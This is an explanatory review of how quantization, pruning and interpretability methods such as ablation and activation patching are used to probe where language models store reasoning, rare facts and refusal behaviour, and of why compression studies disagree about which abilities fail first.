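# Can compression show where a language model keeps its reasoning, rare facts and safety behaviour?

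## How language models are built, compressed and probed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Compression makes the model smaller, usually to save memory. Quantization rounds each weight to a coarser grid of values so that it takes fewer bits, and pruning deletes some of the weights. At 16 bits each, the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take up 350 gigabytes. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) compares this with the 192 gigabytes of memory on Nvidia's B200 processor.

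Compression is also useful in research, because it damages a model unevenly and the pattern of damage may show how the model is organised. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, for example, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) rounded a single matrix of a model to 3 bits, left the rest unchanged, and scored the model again on reasoning problems. If a model could no longer do mathematics after such a change, that would not prove that its mathematical ability is located in that matrix, because the matrix might just be sensitive to rounding. Interpreting the result requires knowing what a single matrix does in the model and how rounding changed it.

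### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Details differ between families, but the design of Llama, Meta's series of open-weight models, has influenced later families such as Qwen and Mistral. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes that design in full.

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, point out. A table then turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, is a list of 1,600 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it:

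h_new = h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the running vector at one token's position, called the residual stream, norm rescales it to a standard length, and F is the block's computation. Because blocks only add to the stream, a value that an early block adds stays there until a later block cancels it. The model still runs if a block is removed, because h passes through unchanged.

Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block has several heads, and each head uses three matrices to give every token a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. An output matrix then maps the results of all the heads back into the stream.

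The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. It has three matrices, known as the gate, up and down projections:

MLP(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

The gate and up projections each expand x into a vector three or four times as long. SiLU is a smooth function that squashes strongly negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The symbol ⊙ means that the two long vectors are multiplied entry by entry, so the gate controls how much of each entry gets through. The down projection then shrinks the result to the width of the stream. These three projections and the attention block's query, key, value and output matrices make seven large matrices per layer. When an experiment damages "one component", it is often one of these seven, and otherwise a head or a whole layer.

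After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If "Rome" has a logit of 12 and "Paris" has a logit of 9, "Rome" is e³ (about 20) times as probable as "Paris", whatever the other logits are. The answer margin is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one, and it equals the gap between their logits. Accuracy can miss large changes in this margin, which may shrink from 3 to 0.5 while the model still gives the same answer.

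### Rounding the weights

Lin and colleagues write plain rounding to N bits as Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where the step Δ is the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1). For example, if the largest weight in absolute value in a group of five is −0.80, the step is 0.80/4 = 0.20 at 3 bits and 0.80/8 = 0.10 at 4 bits.

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.04 | −0.46 |
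| Integer stored at 3 bits | −4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Weight recovered at 3 bits | −0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Integer stored at 4 bits | −8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Weight recovered at 4 bits | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.50 |

The computer keeps the small integers and one step size for the group. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, and each bit removed doubles the step. The largest weight sets the step for the whole group. Changing −0.80 to −4.00 raises the 3-bit step to 1.00, and the other four weights then all round to zero. Practical schemes limit this effect by giving each small group of weights its own step; Lin and colleagues used groups of 128. Some schemes also round the activations, the values that a model computes as it runs.

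Plain rounding treats each weight separately. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds the weights in turn and adjusts those not yet rounded so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. If two inputs always carry the same value and rounding raises the first weight by 0.08, lowering the second by 0.08 cancels the error, though rounding the second weight may then introduce a new one. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) finds the input channels with the largest activations, multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides the inputs by the same factor. The scaling itself leaves the product unchanged but makes the rounding error on those channels relatively smaller.

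Both methods need calibration data, which is sample text used to determine how to round. Two 3-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain different errors in the same matrix, so the bit width alone doesn't fully describe the damage. Selective quantization, or precision ablation, means lowering the precision of one chosen component while keeping everything else at full precision.

### Deleting weights, heads and layers

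Pruning a weight means setting it to zero, and the share of weights deleted is the sparsity. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values, but it ignores the inputs those weights multiply. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed Wanda, which scores each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of its input on calibration text. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 0.8 on an input of size 1 scores 0.8. Wanda would therefore delete the 0.8 weight first, the reverse of magnitude pruning. Some inputs in language models are much larger than others, and the most extreme are called massive activations. Wanda compares weights only with others that feed the same output, so at 50% sparsity every output loses half of its inputs.

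SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) works more like GPTQ. It estimates how much error deleting each weight would leave after the best available correction, deletes the weights where that error is small, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Because Wanda leaves the remaining weights unchanged and SparseGPT does not, it is harder with SparseGPT to attribute a lost ability to the deleted weights alone.

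These rules pick out individual weights. A stricter pattern called 2:4 zeroes two of every four consecutive weights, which some Nvidia chips can use to run faster. Structured pruning removes larger pieces, such as rows or columns of a matrix. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed entire attention heads from models after training. Removing a layer means dropping both of its blocks, so the residual stream continues unchanged.

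### Testing what a component does

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network computes its outputs, also delete heads, but they do so to test whether a behaviour depends on them. In zero ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros during a run and check whether the behaviour suffers. In mean ablation, they replace it with the component's average output over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a component's output is always close to 5, for example, later layers may depend on that constant, and zeroing the output removes the constant along with anything informative.

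Both ablations are unselective. To complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a model has to register that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and which landmark it names, and an ablation that disrupts any of these will hurt the answer. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with the one from a different run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of every MLP. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one MLP's output with the saved version, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", repeating this for each MLP. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a large shift suggests that the patched MLP carries information about the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence could instead test where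 the model represents the language.

What a patch tests depends on its direction. Putting an activation from the altered prompt into the normal run ("noising") tests whether the component is necessary, and putting a normal activation into the altered run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient. If an answer requires components A and B together, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising either one alone does not restore it. If A and B are each enough alone, denoising finds them both, but noising one at a time finds neither, because the other still produces the answer. Compressing part of a working model is closer to noising and also misses components that have backups. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out mathematically which interactions between components are missed by any method that patches a single site at a time.

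Patched activations can also come from another version of the model instead of a different prompt. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) put activations from a full-precision model into its quantized copy to test whether the copy could still use them.

Activation patching is expensive, since each patch takes a fresh run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations that one could patch for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model. Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all of the effects together:

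effect ≈ (a_other − a_here) · ∂L/∂a

The first factor is the change that the patch would make to activation a. The second is the gradient, meaning how fast the measured output L responds to a small change in a. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to compute every term. Nanda estimated that this reduces the computation about 30,000-fold for patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

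Attribution patching assumes that the network responds linearly. Where the response is flat near the starting point and steep further on, the gradient is close to zero and the estimate misses a component that matters. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes one remedy, which averages the gradient along a path between the two inputs. The estimate can also be too high, as in a case that Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) plot in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, where the response levels off. Nanda recommends the method for small pieces such as head outputs, warns against it for the whole residual stream, and treats it as a way to generate hypotheses. Kramár and colleagues use it this way, ranking components by the estimate and then checking the top ones with real patches.

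The logit lens reads a model's intermediate state without changing it. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers had added zero. This produces a ranking of tokens that can be read as a provisional prediction. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The ranking shows what can be decoded at that point, which may differ from what later layers use. The lens also fails on some models, because a layer may encode information in a form that the unembedding does not fit. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by training a small translation step for each layer.

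### How researchers measure the three targets

Compression studies have traditionally reported perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. Perplexity helps detect general damage, but it does not measure reasoning, rare facts or safety behaviour separately.

The common tests of multi-step reasoning are GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take several arithmetic steps each, and the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Graders usually check only the final answer. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues averaged three runs for most of their models to make the scores more stable. They also used MuSiQue, whose questions require chaining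 several facts. They supplied no documents with these questions, so a wrong answer may occur because the model lacks a fact or because it failed to connect facts it has.

Tests of factual knowledge often use fixed templates. Pararel, which Zhou and colleagues used, pairs a subject and a relation with a single target. For example, the subject may be a landmark and the target the city it stands in. A template does not show whether a fact is rare, so researchers measure rarity separately. Some count how often the answer appears in a large body of text. Others use the popularity of the entity in the question, often estimated from its Wikipedia page views. These measures can give different results. For example, a question about which country an obscure village is in has a rare entity but a very common answer.

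Safety behaviour mostly means refusing harmful requests. Researchers send the model a list of such requests and report the share it declines, ideally alongside its refusal rate on harmless requests, since a model that declines everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. They classify the replies by searching for stock refusal phrases or by having a second model judge them. The choice of method matters a great deal when compression is severe, because a badly damaged model may produce gibberish. A phrase search counts gibberish as a failure to refuse, even though it contains nothing harmful.

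## What lost accuracy can show about location

When rounding one matrix to 3 bits lowers a model's score on mathematics, the matrix may do something that mathematics requires and other tasks do not. The score could instead have fallen because rounding changed this matrix more than it would have changed others, because the model relies on the matrix for every kind of text, or because the model had only slightly favoured the correct answer on many of the questions.

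### How the loss responds to changed weights

A model's loss, L, measures how badly it predicts a text. It is the average, over all tokens, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, and perplexity is e raised to that number. When compression changes the weights slightly, a Taylor expansion estimates how much the loss changes:

ΔL ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ lists the change in each weight (its new value minus its old one), and the gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H is a square table of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes, so the diagonal entries are the curvatures for single weights. The first term sums gᵢδᵢ over all weights, and the second sums ½Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ over all pairs (i, j).

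In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used this expansion in *Optimal Brain Damage* to choose which weights to delete from a network that read handwritten digits. The network had about 2,600 adjustable weights, which gave its Hessian 6.5 million entries, so they simplified the expansion. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and they ignored the off-diagonal entries and all terms above second order. Deleting a weight u changes it by −u, so the predicted increase in loss is ½hu², where h is the curvature of the loss for that weight. Deleting a small weight can therefore raise the loss more than deleting a large one, if the small weight's curvature is high enough. The predictions were good until they had deleted about 30% of the weights. After that, the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the ignored interactions between weights had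 begun to affect it.

A few years later Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian and called their method Optimal Brain Surgeon. In every problem they examined, many off-diagonal entries were as large as the diagonal ones. They tested magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned to detect when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each method deleted a different weight, and only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still do the task, since retraining did not fix the other two. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion, an idea that GPTQ and SparseGPT build on.

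The off-diagonal entries also affect what lost accuracy can show about location. Suppose again that two weights always receive the same input, and that the loss rises by the square of the error in their sum. Raising one weight by 0.08 increases the loss by 0.0064. Raising both by 0.08 increases it by 0.0256, four times as much, whereas equal and opposite errors cancel, as they do in GPTQ. The harm from changing one weight therefore depends on how the other has changed, so it makes little sense to ask how important either is alone.

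The assumption that the gradient is zero is also questionable. *Align, Then Correct* (2026) reports that current quantization methods still make it. *BARQ* (2026) bounds the error of the expansion, and in that bound smaller rounding errors control the higher-order terms but do not by themselves remove the gradient term. The assumption is even weaker for a single ability. A model may be at a minimum of its average training loss but not of its loss on refusals or competition mathematics, so a small change to its weights can raise its score on one of these by chance.

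### Rounding error and curvature

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, derived a version of the expansion in which two causes of damage appear as separate factors:

rise in perplexity ≈ α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … (one term for each matrix)

The factor t² is the relative rounding error, the sum of the squared changes to a matrix's weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. The factor α reflects how steeply perplexity curves around that matrix's weights, and it does not depend on the rounding method. Rounding a matrix with α = 100 and t² = 0.01 adds 1 to perplexity, and so does rounding one with α = 10 and t² = 0.1. The rise in perplexity alone therefore does not show whether a matrix has a large α or a large rounding error.

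The formula leaves out interactions between weights. This is reasonable when rounding errors are as often positive as negative and unrelated to one another, because their products then cancel on average. GPTQ is designed to make its errors depend on one another, and Malinovskii and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover the objective GPTQ minimises. For their own rounding method, the formula predicted the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B well from 3 to 8 bits.

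Two matrices at the same bit width can have very different rounding errors. A symmetric 3-bit grid, slightly different from the one in the earlier example, has seven levels, from −3 to 3 times the step. If the largest weight in a matrix is 0.09, the step is 0.03 and rounding moves no weight by more than 0.015. Adding a single weight of 0.9 raises the step to 0.3, so every weight smaller than 0.15 in absolute value rounds to zero, including all the original ones. If the original weights were spread evenly between −0.09 and 0.09, their average squared error is now 36 times as large. Using a separate step for each small group of weights limits the effect of a large weight to its own group, but a matrix with large weights in many groups still has more error. If an experimenter rounds each matrix to 3 bits in turn, the one that hurts mathematics most may just be the one with the most uneven weights.

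It is less clear how far to trust the expansion at practical bit widths. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Sensitive Weights via Post-quantization Integral*, rounded Llama 3.2 1B to 4 bits and found that the loss rose by 0.100, while their estimates of the two terms came to about 0.001. They concluded that rounding had moved the weights too far for a second-order expansion, but their measurements of smaller moves suggest that the form of the expansion held and that the weak point was probably their estimate of the Hessian. When they moved the weights all the way, a tenth of the way and a hundredth of the way to their rounded values, the loss rose by 0.099, 0.00091 and 0.0000092 after subtracting the gradient term. The rise fell about a hundredfold with each tenfold cut, as a quadratic term should. Their Hessian estimate gave a second-order term that was over a thousand times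 too small and had the wrong sign. Interactions between layers also look modest in their data, since the rises from rounding the 16 layers one at a time add up to 0.093, close to the 0.100 from rounding them together. At lower bit widths the errors are larger, and *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) warns that the expansion can then fail badly enough to rank methods in the wrong order.

Curvature estimates are a poor substitute for damaging each matrix and measuring the effect. *HAWQ-V2* (2019) proposed judging a layer by its average curvature instead of its largest. The functions 100x² + y² and 100x² + 99y² have the same largest curvature, but moving both x and y from 0 to 0.1 raises the first by 1.01 and the second by 1.99. In *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role*, HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues (2026) multiplied total curvature by squared rounding error to decide how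 to divide bits among GPT-2's feed-forward matrices, at an average of 3 bits. Perplexity was 121, compared with 54 when every matrix got 3 bits. When they instead rounded one matrix at a time and divided the bits according to the measured effect on the model's output, perplexity fell to 46. The curvature score failed because it used one curvature figure for both matrices of a block and so could hardly distinguish them.

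Even exact values of t and α would not show what a matrix does. Rounding error depends on the spread of the weights, and curvature depends on the text used to compute the loss. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses curvature to edit memorised text out of models. It explains that a direction can be sharply curved for one memorised passage and almost flat on average over a dataset. An experimenter could compute α separately on arithmetic and on history questions. A matrix with a high α on both is important in general. Only a difference between the two values, compared with the same difference in other matrices, begins to suggest a function.

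### Answers that were only just right

The remaining explanation for lost accuracy concerns the task. An answer stays correct unless damage pushes its margin below zero. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, model damage as random noise added to the margin. Under this assumption, an answer's chance of surviving depends only on its margin divided by the scale of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, an answer with a margin of 1 flips about 31% of the time, and an answer with a margin of 4 flips about 2% of the time. These rates are the same wherever the language model stores the two answers, even if both depend on exactly the same weights.

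Multi-step reasoning looks fragile for a similar reason. Suppose a problem takes five steps, each with a margin of 4, and one wrong step ruins the answer. With the same noise, and if the steps fail independently, all five are correct 89% of the time. Doubling the noise reduces this to 42%, while a one-step question is still answered correctly 84% of the time. The long problem loses far more accuracy even though no component specialises in long problems.

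Wang and Bagci found that even random damage spread over a whole model makes short-answer tasks fail in a fairly consistent order, which margins partly predict. A model can therefore lose some tasks before others without being damaged in a particular place. Evidence of location would come from how much rounding each matrix shifts the margins, which experimenters can measure directly. For example, rounding one matrix might shift the margins of arithmetic answers by 2 on average and those of capital-city answers by 0.2, while rounding another does the opposite. How secure the answers were at the start would not explain that difference.

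### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long faced the same problem with brain injuries. A patient who can no longer produce fluent sentences but still understands them shows a single dissociation, in which an injury impairs one ability and spares another. The injured region may handle production, or producing a sentence may just be harder than understanding one, in which case any injury of that size might have had the same effect. A second patient, with an injury elsewhere, who speaks fluently but understands little would make this a double dissociation. Difficulty alone cannot explain both patients, since production would have to be harder than comprehension in one and easier in the other.

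Under the noise model, the same holds for language models. Suppose an undamaged model answers every question correctly, with a margin of 1 on every arithmetic question and 4 on every question about capital cities.

| Damage | Noise in arithmetic margins | Noise in capitals margins | Arithmetic accuracy | Capitals accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2 | 2 | 69% | 98% |
| Component A | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 100% |
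| Component B | 0.5 | 4 | 98% | 84% |

General damage and damage to A give nearly the same scores, though only damage to A affects arithmetic selectively. The result for B rules out a common level of noise, because no single level could make the secure answers fail more often than the insecure ones.

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed random shares of the weights in single matrices of five models with about a billion weights each. They then had another model check the output for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. At least one symptom appeared in 57% of responses after damage to attention matrices and 59% after damage to feed-forward matrices, but the mix of symptoms differed. The difference remained when they compared conditions with the same total number of symptoms, so severity alone does not explain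 it.

A double dissociation supports the claim that some components of a network matter more for one task than for another, but it does not prove that the network has separate modules. Roll and colleagues cite work from 1993 in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits by damaging a small network that had no separate modules.

A model's components do not necessarily fall into groups that match familiar kinds of ability. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits, the smallest parts of a model that can perform a task when everything else is disabled. In five models, they compared five tasks that depend on the form of language, such as grammar, with five that depend on reasoning or knowledge. Circuits for the two kinds of task shared few components, but so did circuits for different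 form tasks, so the low overlap does not by itself show a clean separation between the two kinds. Yet a circuit for one form task did better on other form tasks than on the reasoning and knowledge tasks, a relation that comparing component lists alone would have missed.

### Controls for a claim of localization

Rounding matrices to the same bit width does not damage them equally, so the experimenter has to match the size of the error. One way is to replace rounding with random noise, scaled to the same relative error in every matrix. Matching the error in the weights may not be enough, however. When HosseinpourFardi and colleagues retrained GPT-2's rounded attention weights at 4 bits, the error in the weights rose by 19%, but the error in the attention output fell by 33% and perplexity improved. The error in a matrix's output is therefore worth matching too. Roll and colleagues matched their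 comparisons by model, layer and share of weights zeroed, but acknowledge that this did not perfectly equalise the functional impact.

The chosen components also need a comparison with random ones of equal size, since deleting any 50 heads may hurt a model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model with one missing the targeted weights and one missing random weights. The targeted weights came proportionally from all layers, so the loss of one critical layer could not explain the result. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) tests networks of units linked to theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, and uses the least active units as the control. This test is easier to pass because removing units that are hardly active would do little harm, whatever their function.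 A stricter control would use many random sets of units from the same layers, with activity similar to that of the targeted units. It would also show how much of the harm comes from zeroing itself, which Hanna and colleagues warn can push activations outside their normal range.

The damage must also leave a second task unimpaired. A task with a large margin would survive most damage anyway, so the most convincing second task is one with a smaller margin than the impaired task, which general damage should break first. Good performance on the second task does not prove that the damaged component plays no part in it, because other components may offset the damage, a response called self-repair.

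Scores need a correction for guessing before the experimenter compares losses. Wang and Bagci use

share of ability kept = (accuracy after damage − chance) / (accuracy before damage − chance)

where chance is 25% for a question with four options and usually zero for a free answer. They recomputed, for example, results of Du and colleagues on a model that had to work with longer inputs. The model lost 34 points on GSM8K and 20 on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, so mathematics looked more fragile. After the correction it had lost 48% of its ability on GSM8K and 70% on MMLU. Of 13 published rankings of fragility that Wang and Bagci could recompute, nine shrank, vanished or reversed after this correction or when they compared tasks within one answer format.

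Finally, the effect has to hold on new prompts. A model with 32 layers has 224 large matrices, and an experimenter who tests them all will find a worst one even if none is special. If the model solves each of 30 AIME problems with a probability of one half, and damaging a matrix changes nothing, the lowest of the 224 scores will typically be about 25 percentage points below the average. Averaging three runs reduces this gap to about 15 points. The experimenter should therefore choose the matrix on one set of problems and report its effect on another.

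New prompts also show whether a component supports an ability or only one way of testing it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's text resemble a given type of aphasia. The search used two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. Counts of shared heads must be compared with chance, since two sets in one small model had 3 heads in common when chance would give 2.5. The sets found on the two tasks did share heads, but a set that produced the intended impairment on one task rarely produced it on the other.

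## Which abilities fail first when a whole model is compressed

Researchers who compress every layer of a model disagree about which ability declines first. Zhang and colleagues concluded that pruning damages a model's knowledge before its reasoning. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets and reached the opposite conclusion. The two groups used quite different tests for "knowledge" and "reasoning", which explains a good part of the disagreement but probably not all of it.

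### Two opposite rankings

Zhang and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and smaller Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They used SparseGPT to prune the Llama version, which has 70 billion weights, to increasing levels of sparsity. Between 30% and 40% sparsity, its score on MuSiQue (the questions that chain several facts, asked without documents) fell from 14% to 6%. Its AIME score fell only from 63% to 57% over the same range, then dropped to 27% at 50% sparsity. Knowledge failed first here, but the MuSiQue drop was only eight questions out of 100 in a single run. The Qwen version, which has 32 billion weights, scored between 1% and 5% on MuSiQue at every sparsity up to 50%, too low to show a drop.

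Their explanation is that knowledge depends on the number of weights more than reasoning does. Pruning removes weights, while quantization doesn't, so they recommend quantization for tasks that need a lot of knowledge. To support this explanation, they also gave a 7-billion-weight Qwen model relevant passages with the MuSiQue questions. Its answers then overlapped with the correct ones slightly more than the 32-billion-weight Qwen's answers did without passages, which suggests that the smaller model could still combine facts once it had them. Their quantization results for the 70-billion-weight Llama fit the explanation less well. The scores below are averages of three runs.

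| Version of the model | AIME score | Share of AIME score kept | MuSiQue score | Share of MuSiQue score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 65.6 | – | 13.3 | – |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7 | 102% | 10.3 | 77% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 71% | 4.7 | 35% |
| 50% SparseGPT | 23.3 | 36% | 6.7 | 50% |

The model scored 4.7 on MuSiQue after its weights were rounded to 3 bits and 6.7 after half of them were pruned. That difference is only two questions, so it doesn't show that rounding is worse. But rounding reduced the MuSiQue score by a larger proportion than the AIME score, while pruning did the reverse. The weight-count explanation predicts instead that pruning should damage knowledge more than rounding does.

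Reasoning also failed at different levels of compression depending on the task. At 60% sparsity, the same model solved no AIME problems but still correctly answered 96% of the questions in Temporal Sequences, a four-option test of working out when someone was free. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on harder benchmarks generally collapsed at lower sparsity.

Von Rad and colleagues used Wanda to delete half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. On average, the model kept 84% of its scores on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests. The gap was smaller for Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept 90% and 79%. The knowledge tests were MMLU, two sets of school science questions and two tests of common sense, all multiple-choice. The reasoning tests were GSM8K, a harder set of mathematics problems called MATH-500, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

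These percentages are not corrected for guessing. With that correction, the Llama model kept about 72% of its ability on the knowledge tests and 17% on the reasoning tests, counting its below-chance GPQA score as zero. The gap remains, but the model kept only 43% on MMLU, which depends more on learned facts than the common-sense tests do, compared with 25% on GSM8K. The tests also differ in format. A model can answer an MMLU question correctly by giving the right option slightly more probability than the others, but on GSM8K it has to write out a whole solution.

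### One order under seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci designed their study to separate an ability from the way it is tested. They damaged eight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, in seven ways. Four used random damage. These added noise to every weight matrix in proportion to the spread of its weights, zeroed random weights, silenced random units in the feed-forward blocks, or removed random layers. The other three were Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They wrote down their main predictions, with thresholds for success, before collecting the data to test them.

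The models did 16 tasks of 300 questions each. Six were simple exercises, such as adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities and copying a nonsense word, and ten came from public benchmarks. Wang and Bagci posed every task in four formats. In the first, they compared the probabilities the model gave to a few candidate answers. In the other three, the model had to write the answer alone, inside a template in JSON (a standard data format), or twice, separated by a comma.

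They described the results with one equation:

c ≈ exp(−n·h)

Here c is the share of ability kept after correcting for chance, and h is the strength of the damage, which is the same for every task. The exponent n measures how fragile one task is in one format. At h = 0.2, the model keeps 82% of its ability on a task with n = 1 and 45% on a task with n = 4. At h = 0.5, it keeps 61% and 14%. Under this equation, more damage reduces ability on every task but never changes which tasks lose the most. The equation accounted for 87% to 95% of the variation under noise, zeroed weights and silenced units, and for 70% to 93% under the three compression methods.

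Wang and Bagci tested whether different kinds of damage rank tasks in the same order of fragility, after removing the effect of format. Within a model, the median correlation was 0.90 between two kinds of random damage and 0.875 between compression and random damage. Leaving out the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one lowered the correlation between compression and random damage to 0.73, still far above 0.18, a level seldom exceeded when task labels were shuffled. The order was also similar from one model to another, with median correlations of 0.83 to 0.91 under random damage and about 0.92 under both pruning methods.

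The answer margin in the undamaged model explained about 63% of the variation in fragility between tasks. It predicted fragility better than the model's original accuracy did in six of seven models, so the order does not simply run from hard tasks to easy ones. Under their noise model, in which survival depends on the ratio of margin to noise, the equation can hold at every level of damage only if n is a power of the margin:

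n ∝ 1 / margin^β

In the median model β was close to 2, so halving the margin makes n four times as large. If a model keeps 80% of its ability on one task, it then keeps 0.8⁴, or 41%, on a task with half the margin. This is a rough guide, because Wang and Bagci ran the analysis on data they had already seen and their estimates of β ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. When they removed the effect of the margin, the median correlation between models fell from 0.95 only to 0.68, so the models also share something else that makes certain tasks fragile.

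Some of the tasks bear on the dispute about knowledge and reasoning. Addition problems became more fragile with each extra number, in all 20 testable combinations of model and damage. Knowledge tasks varied in fragility. Naming the capitals of well-known countries was among the most robust tasks in every model, while MMLU questions on subjects such as history and nutrition were more fragile than the average task. Within a task, facts with rarer answers tended to fail first. A study can therefore report that knowledge is robust or fragile depending on which facts it tests.

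The answer format mattered about as much as the task. Under compression, the exponent for writing a bare answer was 1.4 times that for choosing among candidates. It was 2.1 times as large for filling in a JSON template and 6.5 times as large for writing the answer twice. If a model keeps 80% of its ability on a task when it only has to choose, these ratios imply that it keeps 73% when writing a bare answer, 63% with the JSON template and 23% when writing the answer twice. Much of the loss in the last case comes from failing to follow the required format. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors broke that format, and 79% of those still contained the correct answer. Wang and Bagci tested four explanations for why writing an answer twice is more fragile than the longer JSON template, but none was adequate.

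These effects help explain why nine of the 13 published rankings that Wang and Bagci recomputed weakened or reversed. In one of the nine, Li and colleagues rounded models to 3 bits and found GSM8K more fragile than MMLU. After correction for chance, the 7-billion-weight model's losses were 42% on GSM8K and 38% on MMLU.

Other differences remain after accounting for format. When Gromov and colleagues removed 20% of a model's layers, its GSM8K score fell from 50% to 11%, while its MMLU score held even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. The gap that von Rad and colleagues found also seems too large for format alone to explain. Applying the factor of 1.4 to the 72% of ability kept on their knowledge tests gives 63%, still well above the 25% kept on GSM8K. The number of steps in a GSM8K solution could account for much of the remaining gap.

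### Why the shared order says little about location

Adding noise to every matrix makes tasks fail in nearly the same order as pruning with Wanda does. That order therefore cannot be evidence that Wanda happened to delete the weights responsible for the tasks that failed first.

Wang and Bagci predicted a compressed model's scores from damage to other models. They took each task's fragility from models of other families and used the compressed model's scores on four tasks to estimate how badly it was damaged. Their predictions for the other twelve tasks missed by about 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 when they assumed that the model lost the same share of its ability on every task. The predictions were hardly better when they used the compressed model's own fragility under random damage instead. Models from different families have different weights and numbers of layers, so the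 predictions needed no information about where the compressed model carries out any task.

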